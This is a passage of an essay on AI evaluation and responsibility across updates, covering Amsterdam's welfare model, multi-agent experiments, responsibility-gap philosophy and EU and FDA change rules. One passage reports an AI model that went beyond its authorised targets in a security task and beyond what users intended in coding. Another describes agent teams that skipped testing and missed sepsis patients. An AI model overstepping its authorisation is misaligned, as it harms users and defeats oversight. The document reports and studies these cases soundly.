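The lack of a sycophancy test is less surprising given the measures researchers have built. *Measuring What Matters* collected 791 measures from 257 papers, and about 90% of them concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Only 25.4% cover the interaction between a user and the output, where flattery does harm. Among trust measures the share is 96.4%, while most privacy measures examine the data.

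The study also examines how each measure relates to harm. A measure puts a number on an attribute of a system, and a *criterion* states which values are acceptable. A *hazard* is a condition in which the attribute falls outside those values, and harm is what people may then suffer. For a chatbot, the attribute could be how often it agrees with a dangerous plan, and the criterion could be a limit of 1%. Agreeing 5% of the time would then be a hazard, and harm would occur if someone stopped taking their medicine because the chatbot praised the idea. *Measuring What Matters* found little guidance on where to set such limits and little documentation connecting measures to the harm users experience. If these are missing, a developer can report a score, but nobody can tell whether it is good enough.

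These counts cover peer-reviewed computing research, and the database search ended in August 2023. They therefore miss most work on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks.

Even a finding about a model alone can depend on how the prompt is worded. The thesis *Measuring the Machine* reports that in 2022 Google's model LaMDA gave different answers about family depending on whether the prompt used the word "important", "not important" or "unimportant". The thesis concludes that static benchmarks cannot adequately evaluate generative AI, and that evaluators should trace how models, people and institutions influence one another. But one of its remedies is still a test of the model, but a better one, in which evaluators word each question in many ways and compare the spread of answers with those people gave in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs.

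### Amsterdam's reversed bias

A missing test less easily explains what happened to Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a mistaken flag can be distressing. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, left out gender, nationality and age, and consulted outside experts.

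The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals. It did the opposite for applications that had not deserved investigation.

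The gap nearly disappeared. The city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected applications better than an employee could. The city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

| | First version in tests | Reweighted version in tests | Reweighted version in the pilot |
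|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more | About equal | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more |
| Gender | Wrongly flagged men 14% more | Not corrected | Wrongly flagged women 22% more |
| Selecting applications | – | 20% more accurate than caseworkers | No better than caseworkers |

The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more applications than before. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

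A difference between the training data and the city's usual caseload explains the extra flags. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model with the city's help, found that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. For example, a model might catch 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flag 20% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, the model makes 350 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. If only 70 deserve it, the same model makes 49 correct flags and 186 wrong ones, so about four in five of its flags are mistakes. The error rates are the same in both cases, and an assessor who knew the city's figures could have predicted the result. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this problem by raising the score at which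 the model flagged an application.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for some of it. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, women would be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The pilot's applicants may also have differed from earlier ones. A flag counts as wrong only if staff decide that the application did not deserve investigation, and the city admitted that this judgment was open to subjective interpretation. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often when they selected applications themselves, so the pilot's results may partly reflect how staff judged the applications.

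Even before the model was deployed, the choice of measure could change which group it appeared to treat unfairly. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the first version flagged about 346, 137 of them wrongly. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged about 530, 177 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to face a needless investigation, but a flag was more likely to be mistaken if the applicant was Dutch (40% against 33%). The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Reweighting did this for nationality, but it widened the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were mistaken and increased the model's bias against full-time parents.

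The evidence is limited because the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned only totals, to comply with data protection law. The city also could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets.

Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, says people can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred (*Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in a Dutch university's news outlet). Amsterdam's experience only partly supports this. The city's first test found a strong bias before the model had affected any applicants, but the later test gave much less reliable evidence that the bias had gone.

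### One agent or nine

In Amsterdam, the applicants and the way the city used the model changed at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate. An experiment can keep the model the same and change only its surroundings. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models. The same programming task went either to one agent or to a team of nine agents running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

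In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers instructed them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals were deliberately incompatible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which brings the average across all 100 patients above $1,000.

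With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An assessor who knew how a model performed alone, and even how much worse it did in a team on one task, could not have predicted the gap on the other task.

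Much of the sepsis gap came from agents keeping to their own part of the work. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it. Across all five models, single agents outperformed teams by an average of 24 points, but by only 4 once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The same behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task.

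Srinivasan and colleagues chose both programming tasks because earlier research had found a gap there, so the results can't show how common such gaps are. They ran each combination of model and team about 30 times, so chance is a less likely explanation than in Amsterdam. But they tested only Anthropic's models, and used another Claude model to judge what the agents had done.

Counting individual agents' choices can miss a change in group results, because those results also depend on how the choices are distributed among groups. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents sent requests to A or B, and a group finished all eight of its jobs only if A received at least six requests and B at least two. Two groups that each send seven requests to A and two to B both succeed, but if one sends nine to A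 and the other sends five, both fail, even though the total for A is still fourteen. In one condition of the experiment, agents chose A 158 times out of 216, against 160 in a comparison condition, but the choices were distributed differently among the groups, which let nine of the 24 groups finish every job.

### Separate agents for separate people

Agents increasingly work for people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. The study used 77 invented scenarios in four settings and up to five models from three companies.

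In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, an agent shared by the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams with separate agents achieved 30% when the agents could message each other and 7% when they could not. Larger teams also had more agents that never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

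In another setting, agents placed group food orders and booked trips. One person in each group had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Somebody almost always sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then reran failed attempts with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the software. The model's weights were the same in both, so a test of the model alone could not have revealed the difference.

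Instructions could matter even more. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. Opus 5 teams, with one agent per patient, succeeded in 70.5% of cases, against 84.3% for the shared agent. The researchers then told the agents in the teams not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on what relatives told them, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the teams succeeded in 95.3% of cases. An assessor who had tested only the original instructions would have concluded that giving each patient an agent was worse.

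The shared agent in these scenarios also had information about what everyone wanted, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using one agent from the effect of having all the information. Paliskara and colleagues used AI to help write the scenarios, and no real patients or customers took part. The experiments show that a model's surroundings can greatly affect what it does, but they don't measure how large the effect is in products that people already use.

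### Where model tests carry over

Some findings about a model still hold when the system around it changes. When each urgent patient in the simulated clinic gave all the relevant facts in a single call, teams running on GPT-5.6-terra succeeded 89.6% of the time and the shared agent 89.9%. With Sonnet 5, the teams succeeded 85.2% of the time and the shared agent 88.7%. The gaps were generally larger when the facts arrived over several calls, which suggests that a model test is more informative when the work needs little coordination.

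A fault in what a model predicts can also appear wherever the model is used. The American software that used the cost of care as a substitute for illness underestimated Black patients' needs at one hospital, and the same bias appeared in the manufacturer's national data. Hospitals could respond to the scores in different ways, but none could make the software predict illness instead of cost.

OpenAI also found in two different tests that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had found that it was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. The company later built a test around the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents working on a security task caused serious harm. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that in this test, without its product safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of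 cases and Astra in none. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both later tests favour Astra, but one suggests the problem is gone and the other that it has halved. Either result would be enough for a customer choosing between the models, but one deciding whether Astra is safe enough to leave unattended would want to know which is closer to the truth. The 48% figure also does not predict what Sol's users would have experienced, because OpenAI believes its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the original incident.

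Model tests therefore seem better at finding faults and ranking versions than at showing that a system is safe enough. This conclusion is tentative because OpenAI's comparisons are between tests, and Amsterdam is a single city.

### A comparison that could settle the matter

A better study would record predictions before release and check them afterwards. The triage provider from the earlier example could run one with the twelve hospitals that licensed its system. Before an update, researchers would use tests of the model to predict how many seriously ill patients each hospital would wrongly give low priority, and how many of those patients would be older. The hospitals would then switch to the new version in random order, so that researchers would not mistake the effect of an outbreak in one month for an effect of the update.

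To count the mistakes, doctors would need to check a random sample of all patients, without knowing which version had assessed them. Checking only the cases staff had already questioned would miss the mistakes that nobody noticed.

The researchers would also make a second set of predictions using facts about each hospital, such as how many nurses it has and how often they overrule the software. The model would be a good enough unit for predicting missed patients if these predictions were hardly more accurate than the first set, but not if they were much more accurate. For example, if an assessor predicts from tests that an update will reduce missed patients from 10% to 8%, and the rate falls to 8% in one hospital but rises to 12% in another, the assessor needs to know what differs between the hospitals.

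One update would not be enough, because a test can predict the effect of one change and miss the next. The researchers should also try at least two different models in the same hospitals, to see whether the one that does better in tests also does better in use. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap like the invented one between 80 and 98 mistakes per 800 people, they would need more than 3,000 patients in each group, or nearly four times as many people in total as Amsterdam had in its pilot. Simulated agents are easier to recruit, but running them takes a lot of computing. According to Paliskara and colleagues, running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens.

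Even accurate predictions would answer only the questions the researchers asked. Researchers might use a test to predict exactly how many innocent people a fraud model will flag in two welfare offices, but each office decides whether to hear from those people before stopping their benefits.

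## Who answers for a system that keeps changing

People whose benefits are stopped by an office that never heard from them know whom to blame. Blame is harder to assign when several organisations keep changing the system that did the harm. If the unit of assessment is narrow, such as the model, its maker can answer for it, but the cause of the harm may lie elsewhere. A wide unit, such as a hospital and everything it uses, is more likely to include the cause, but it also includes so many people that perhaps none of them will have to answer.

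### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that for some harms done by learning machines, nobody can fairly be blamed. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, since no instructions, even unwritten ones, cover that.

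Matthias gives five reasons why this arrangement fails for learning machines:

1. Programmers lose control over what they make. They can check an ordinary program line by line, but they can't read what a neural network has learned.
2. The machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour.
3. A machine that has to adapt must learn while people are using it, so it will make mistakes in use.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it has more information than its operator, works too fast, or is meant for places with no expert.
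5. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks like automated diagnosis.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses an important meeting, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay.

The third reason applies to few products now on sale, since most stop learning until someone decides to release a new version. If a hospital's system behaves differently on Tuesday because someone retrained it on Monday night, that person could have delayed the change. The fifth reason doesn't cover all of Matthias's own examples, because society can do without one of them, a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child.

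The first reason still holds, since a locked network is as hard to interpret as one that is still learning. But someone who can't predict a particular mistake can still have control. A dog's owner may not know whom it will bite, but can keep it on a lead. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". It seems to be the main point, because the manufacturer controls the decision to sell. Matthias also says that statistics about how well most lifts perform don't help settle who is responsible, because they can't guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. But we judge surgeons partly by the odds they knew when they decided to operate. Similarly, a company that releases a model knowing that it misses three strokes in a hundred has chosen to take that risk, even though it didn't choose which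 patients the model would fail.

*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* gives a similar reply. People who release agents for which no human can fairly be held responsible, it argues, have decided to trust the learning algorithm and do without social practices that assign responsibility. On this view, people create the responsibility gap by choice.

### Agents that modify themselves

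In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) ask whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They are responding to the philosophers Floridi and Sanders, who argue that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents.

Their answer depends on distinguishing the user's view of an agent from the designer's, which includes the table that controls what the agent does. If the agent cannot modify this table, the designer can see a difference between the agent and a human being. Such an agent is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. At the other extreme, an agent can modify the whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, but its designer still has "strong moral responsibility".

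In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, written after Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to post racist tweets, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) repeat their earlier claim that buyers, trainers and deployers share responsibility with designers, and that not knowing how an agent will eventually behave is itself an ethical lapse. Microsoft had built filters and stress-tested Tay, and may not have foreseen this particular attack. But its developers should have expected some kind of surprise, because software that learns from the public can always produce one. Miller and colleagues say that, at a minimum, people should have monitored Tay closely during its first 24 hours, which would have kept its offensive tweets from the public.

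Both sides agree that developers can't fully predict how learning software will behave. Matthias treats this as an excuse, while Miller and colleagues treat it as a reason to take more care before release. The second view is more convincing when the developer could have held the product back, because a developer who releases software knowing it is unpredictable has chosen to take that risk.

However, ignorance seems blameworthy only when someone could have found out, or could have waited until somebody else did. A hospital can study a system's test results and ask sensible questions, and still not know what next month's retraining will do.

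### Many hands

When designers, trainers, buyers and deployers share responsibility, it can be hard to hold any of them to account. This is the *problem of many hands*, which arises when many people contribute to a wrong, to different extents and at different times. Frank and Klincewicz give the example of the Ariane rocket disaster, which, as far as they know, involved no AI. Programmers had reused old code.

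In a responsibility gap, nobody has enough control over what happens, while in a problem of many hands, several people each have some control and can blame the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make this harder to give. People may also assume that someone else has checked the work, as AI agents in teams seemed to do in the sepsis experiment. Updates make these problems worse because the engineers who trained the first version may have left before anyone trains later versions.

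### When experience goes out of date

A doctor who uses a tool every day learns when to trust it, and an update can make that experience misleading. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which discharged patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor, who still trusts the software for these patients, may now make worse decisions about them.

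In a game that tested this idea, online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI assistant that was right 80% of the time. Accepting the advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, but they earned nothing for that object. Someone who always accepted the advice would break even on average, so making money required learning which objects the assistant got wrong, such as blue squares.

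Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors, but if it also introduced errors on new kinds of objects, they did worse than workers whose assistant had stayed at 80%. The workers found out after every round whether they had been right. A doctor may not learn for weeks that a decision was wrong, and so could take much longer to adjust to a new version.

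Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the underlying problem *update opacity*. It occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why its current version and an earlier version give different outputs for the same input. Most explanation tools don't help, because they explain the current version without comparing it with the earlier one. Human experts also change their minds without telling anyone, but Hatherley replies that we can ask them why, and that each of them affects far fewer decisions than a model does.

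Update opacity can deprive a doctor of the knowledge needed to control a system, so it can create a responsibility gap even if the system never learns by itself. But developers can make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues trained new models with an extra penalty for errors that the old model had not made. Up to a point, this made the updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. A provider that ignores compatibility can therefore be asked to justify that choice.

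### Two changes and one patient

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a system that helps doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. New firmware on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, so the provider retrains the model. The model gets slightly better overall, but its recommendations for some elderly patients shift. Four days later a registrar, a hospital doctor in specialist training, keeps a patient under observation who should have gone to a specialist stroke centre, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the registrar knew about the change.

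Suppose the hospital has changed something too. The software gives each patient a score and recommends a transfer if the score reaches a cut-off, which the provider lets hospitals choose. Transfers have been tying up ambulances, so the hospital raises its cut-off from 60 to 65. In the same week, the retraining lowers some older patients' scores by five points. A 79-year-old woman who would have scored 67 now scores 62:

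| Changes made | Her score | Cut-off | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67 | 60 | Transfer |
| Retraining only | 62 | 60 | Transfer |
| Higher cut-off only | 67 | 65 | Transfer |
| Both | 62 | 65 | Observe |

The provider and the hospital can each say truthfully that their own change would have been harmless to her without the other. Who has to answer depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | What went wrong | Who answers |
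|---|---|---|
| The model | It scores some older patients too low | The provider |
| The AI system with its settings | The new cut-off doesn't suit the new scores | The provider and the hospital, which each designed a part |
| The sociotechnical system | Nobody told the staff about either change | The hospital's managers |
| The practice | Doctors have no shared standard for relying on software that changes | The profession, so perhaps nobody in particular |
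| The process | Months of good results taught the registrar to trust the system | Whoever made the decisions along the way |
| The procedure for changes | Nobody tested the two changes together | Whoever approved them |

An inquiry into the model alone might find little wrong, because the new version is more accurate overall and, with the old cut-off, would have sent this woman to the stroke centre. Investigating the hospital would reveal the new cut-off and the failure to warn staff, but might understate the provider's responsibility.

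The choice of unit also affects whether the registrar is responsible. On the artifact view, the registrar used the software as its designers intended and has nothing to answer for. On the practice view, a doctor is supposed to examine the patient as well as read the score. If the woman had obvious signs of a major stroke, the registrar should have acted on them whatever the software recommended.

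### Judging the system and assigning the duties

These allocations conflict less if the unit we assess can differ from the party we hold responsible. Brey, for example, assesses whole arrangements of people and things but holds only people responsible. Similarly, a safety inspector can find a road junction dangerous, then ask the council to cut back a hedge and drivers to slow down.

In the stroke case, we can judge the sociotechnical system as a whole and assign duties to whoever controls each part. The provider should test the model on older patients at every cut-off it allows, and tell hospitals what has changed. The hospital should try a new cut-off on recent cases with the current model, then tell its staff. The registrar should question a score that doesn't fit the patient, as far as time and information allow.

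Ferrario and Hatherley propose a way to document some of these duties. The provider discloses an important change, the hospital acknowledges it, and doctors see a short notice in the software, for example that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Announcing every update would overwhelm doctors, so the provider measures several aspects of the system and discloses an update only if the results differ from those at deployment by more than a set amount. If the provider decides that a change is too small to disclose, it is responsible for that decision.

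Whether a provider has to tell anyone about an update can depend on which measurements it records. Suppose an update raises the share of strokes caught from 90% to 91% overall but lowers it from 90% to 80% for patients over 75. A provider that records only the overall figure sees a change of 1 point. One that records both figures and adds the sizes of the changes sees 11 points. With a threshold of 5 points, only the second provider would have to tell anyone.

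Measuring change from a fixed starting point causes another problem when the provider goes back to the original version. The distance is then zero, so the rule requires no notice, even to a doctor who has only used later versions. Also comparing each update with the version it replaces would solve this.

A notice could also shift blame onto the registrar without helping them much. A registrar who reads that recommendations "may differ" still doesn't know whether to trust a score of 62 more or less than before. Clicking to acknowledge the notice shows that they saw it, but not that they understood it.

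Even with better notices, assigning duties by control leaves some problems. The provider controls the scores and the hospital controls the cut-off, but neither controls the combination unless a contract or a regulator gives one of them that job. A provider might also offer hospitals more settings in order to pass responsibility on to them.

Control also doesn't determine how to divide the blame after a failure. Both changes were necessary for the woman's harm, but the provider deserves more of the blame if it knew that older patients' scores had fallen and kept quiet. Whether either party would have to pay compensation is a separate, legal question.

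Finally, a patient might be harmed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, even if everyone did their duty. Matthias is right that blaming someone would then be unjust, and he points out that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, which could pay for her care. She may also want someone to explain what happened and make sure it doesn't happen again, and the provider and the hospital can owe her that even if neither was at fault.

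## Which unit the law assesses, and when a change reopens the assessment

Lawmakers, unlike philosophers, have to specify a unit of assessment that inspectors can identify and the kind of event that requires a new assessment. Companies need to know before they release an update whether their existing approval still holds. The law is therefore good evidence about which units people can define and check, but weaker evidence about which unit matters morally, since lawmakers may choose one because it is easy to inspect.

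### Assessment and monitoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or parts of regulated products such as lifts. Others are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in an annex, such as hiring, education or the triage of emergency patients. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy.

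Under the Act, the unit of assessment is the AI system together with its *intended purpose*. As Ferrario notes, the Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions the provider specifies. An intended purpose is therefore much like a use plan written by the provider.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers also assess most systems on the list of purposes themselves, without an outside body. Biometric systems are the main exception. A triage system that also counts as a medical device instead follows the medical device procedure, which may involve an outside assessor.

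After release, the provider must monitor whether the system still meets the requirements. Ferrario expected that in February 2026 the Commission would publish a template for monitoring plans, which might have shown what providers have to measure. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, dropped the compulsory template. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template.

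None of these high-risk duties applies yet in December 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The Act therefore provides no evidence yet of how well its boundaries work.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it.

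Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Suppose a provider documents that it will retrain its triage system every month and that the system will never miss more than 12% of seriously ill patients in any age group. A retrained version that stays within that limit needs no new assessment, but one that misses 15% of seriously ill patients over 75 is outside the documented limit. The assessment of such a system therefore also covers part of the procedure for changing it.

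The Act's wording leaves some doubt about how much evidence is needed to reopen an assessment. The definition covers a change if compliance "is affected" as a result, while the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to a change that "may affect" compliance. Recitals explain a law but are not binding. The difference still matters for retraining, because a provider often can't tell whether retraining has affected fairness without running new tests. If a possible effect is enough, the assessment reopens even when the provider doesn't know whether fairness has changed.

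Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tries the definition on a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The human resources department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably substantial. Several smaller changes are much harder to classify:

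- The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

Any of these could change who gets a job. Whether they reopen the assessment depends largely on what the initial assessment anticipated, so providers, as Schnurr points out, have a strategic choice about how broadly to write it. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but saves work later. That seems reasonable if somebody independent checks whether the provider really tested everything on its list, but the law doesn't require such a check for most of the listed purposes.

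### Changes that fall between systems

Schnurr's hardest case is a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. System D allocates beds, partly based on C's output. A's vendor releases an update that makes A more accurate for elderly patients. The documented plan for A covers this update, so it is probably not substantial.

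Suppose A used to give an 80-year-old patient a risk of 12% and now gives 8%, and C monitors patients closely only if their risk is above 10%. Even if the new figure is better, C may now warn the nurses later than it should, because its makers tested its alarms with the old figures. The patient may be less safe even though nobody has changed C and no single system has undergone a substantial modification. An assessor of the hospital's whole surgical pathway could find the problem, but the Act's test applies to one system at a time.

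Small updates can also add up. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees much of the Act, consider checking periodically whether a series of minor changes has amounted to a substantial one. To catch a slow decline, these checks would have to compare the current system with the version originally assessed. Schnurr also warns that too broad a definition would discourage companies from improving their products. Companies including Apple and Microsoft support the research series and would benefit from a narrow definition, but the hospital example is a problem under any definition.

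General-purpose chatbots have no initial assessment of this kind to compare a change with. If a company builds a tool on one to filter job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. If a company instead gives all its staff a chatbot and people in human resources gradually start using it to compare candidates, the company may end up with a hiring system that nobody decided to deploy, and how the law applies is less clear.

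In June 2026, Schnurr said the AI Office was still developing its guidelines on substantial modification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk and leave providers' obligations to later documents. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

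### Sameness over time and between copies

Ferrario claims that the Act already contains an implicit test of whether a system remains the same system over time. The conformity assessment sets a baseline, monitoring tracks the system against it, and a substantial modification produces what Recital 128 calls "a new AI system". Ferrario thinks this test closely matches the identity criteria based on function and trustworthiness, except that the Act does not combine its requirements into a single level.

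The match is real, but "new" may mean less in law than it appears to. Schnurr draws on the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, the source of the idea of substantial modification. According to the guide, a manufacturer whose modified product counts as new does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. If the product were new in the philosopher's sense, the old tests would have been on a different product. It makes more sense to read "new" as a legal label meaning that somebody has to check again, which fits the conclusion that an assessor can reopen one finding and keep the rest.

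Ferrario also claims that the Act has no test for whether two systems are the same at a given time, and mostly leaves the matter to the laws on particular products. Under those laws, for example, a maker of medical devices can rely on another device's clinical data by showing that the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar. But such tests apply to whole products, not to an AI component inside one, and no product law supplies a test for systems that are high-risk only because of their purpose.

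This could cause trouble when an authority has to decide, after a serious incident at one hospital, whether to withdraw the system from other hospitals. It could also cause trouble when a reseller offers the same software under another name, so that complaints about it end up in separate files, or when a public buyer has to decide whether a more expensive version is really a different product, as in Ferrario's airport example.

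The July amendment, which came after Ferrario's paper, narrows the gap slightly. It exempts older systems from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly after those duties start to apply. According to a recital, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same "type and model" if the design stays unchanged. The law therefore now relies on copies being the same, but the amendment doesn't define "type" or "model".

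The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged. A company that redesigns an old hiring system to make it fairer could take on every high-risk duty, while a competitor that leaves its biased system alone could keep selling it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are never redesigned.

Another part of the amendment separates copies more clearly. If a hospital substantially modifies its copy of a high-risk system, it replaces the original company as the provider of that copy. The company normally still has to share documentation and known failure modes and provide technical access. But according to Schnurr, the Act doesn't appear to require the hospital to tell the company about the modification. That notice would have been especially useful in the triage case, where both were changing the system at once.

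### The deployer's process

Article 27 of the Act assesses something wider than the AI system. It requires certain deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a system with one of the listed high-risk purposes. They include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The deployer has to describe:

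- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- who is likely to be affected, and what harm they may suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

This is fairly close to assessing the sociotechnical system. A welfare office would have to describe its caseworkers' review, and update the description if it later cut its reviewing staff. Article 27 therefore suggests that lawmakers can set a workable boundary around an organisation's use of AI by asking it about a process it runs.

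It has two weaknesses. First, the deployer decides whether the facts have changed enough to need an update, and an office that has just cut staff to save money has little reason to check carefully. Second, many deployers are exempt. The retailer in Schnurr's example would not have to assess its hiring process, because it is a private company that provides no public service.

The July amendment makes the assessment easier to complete. Deployers can refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and the AI Office must produce a questionnaire for them. A questionnaire will help a small clinic that has never done an assessment before, but it can also encourage people to treat the assessment as a formality.

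### Plans for change in American device law

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change in what it is for. Since late 2022 the law has allowed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the changes described in the plan without asking for permission each time.

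The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. It also states whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every device will get the same change or different sites will get different ones.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, and what results the new version has to achieve.
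- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes may affect one another, and what they will do together.

These plans come closer than any other rule here to assessing the procedure for changing a system. They also address differences between copies, because a maker that wants each hospital's device to learn separately has to say so and explain how it will test the results. The device is still the unit assessed, since the FDA approves it together with the procedure and expects the changes to keep the device within its intended use.

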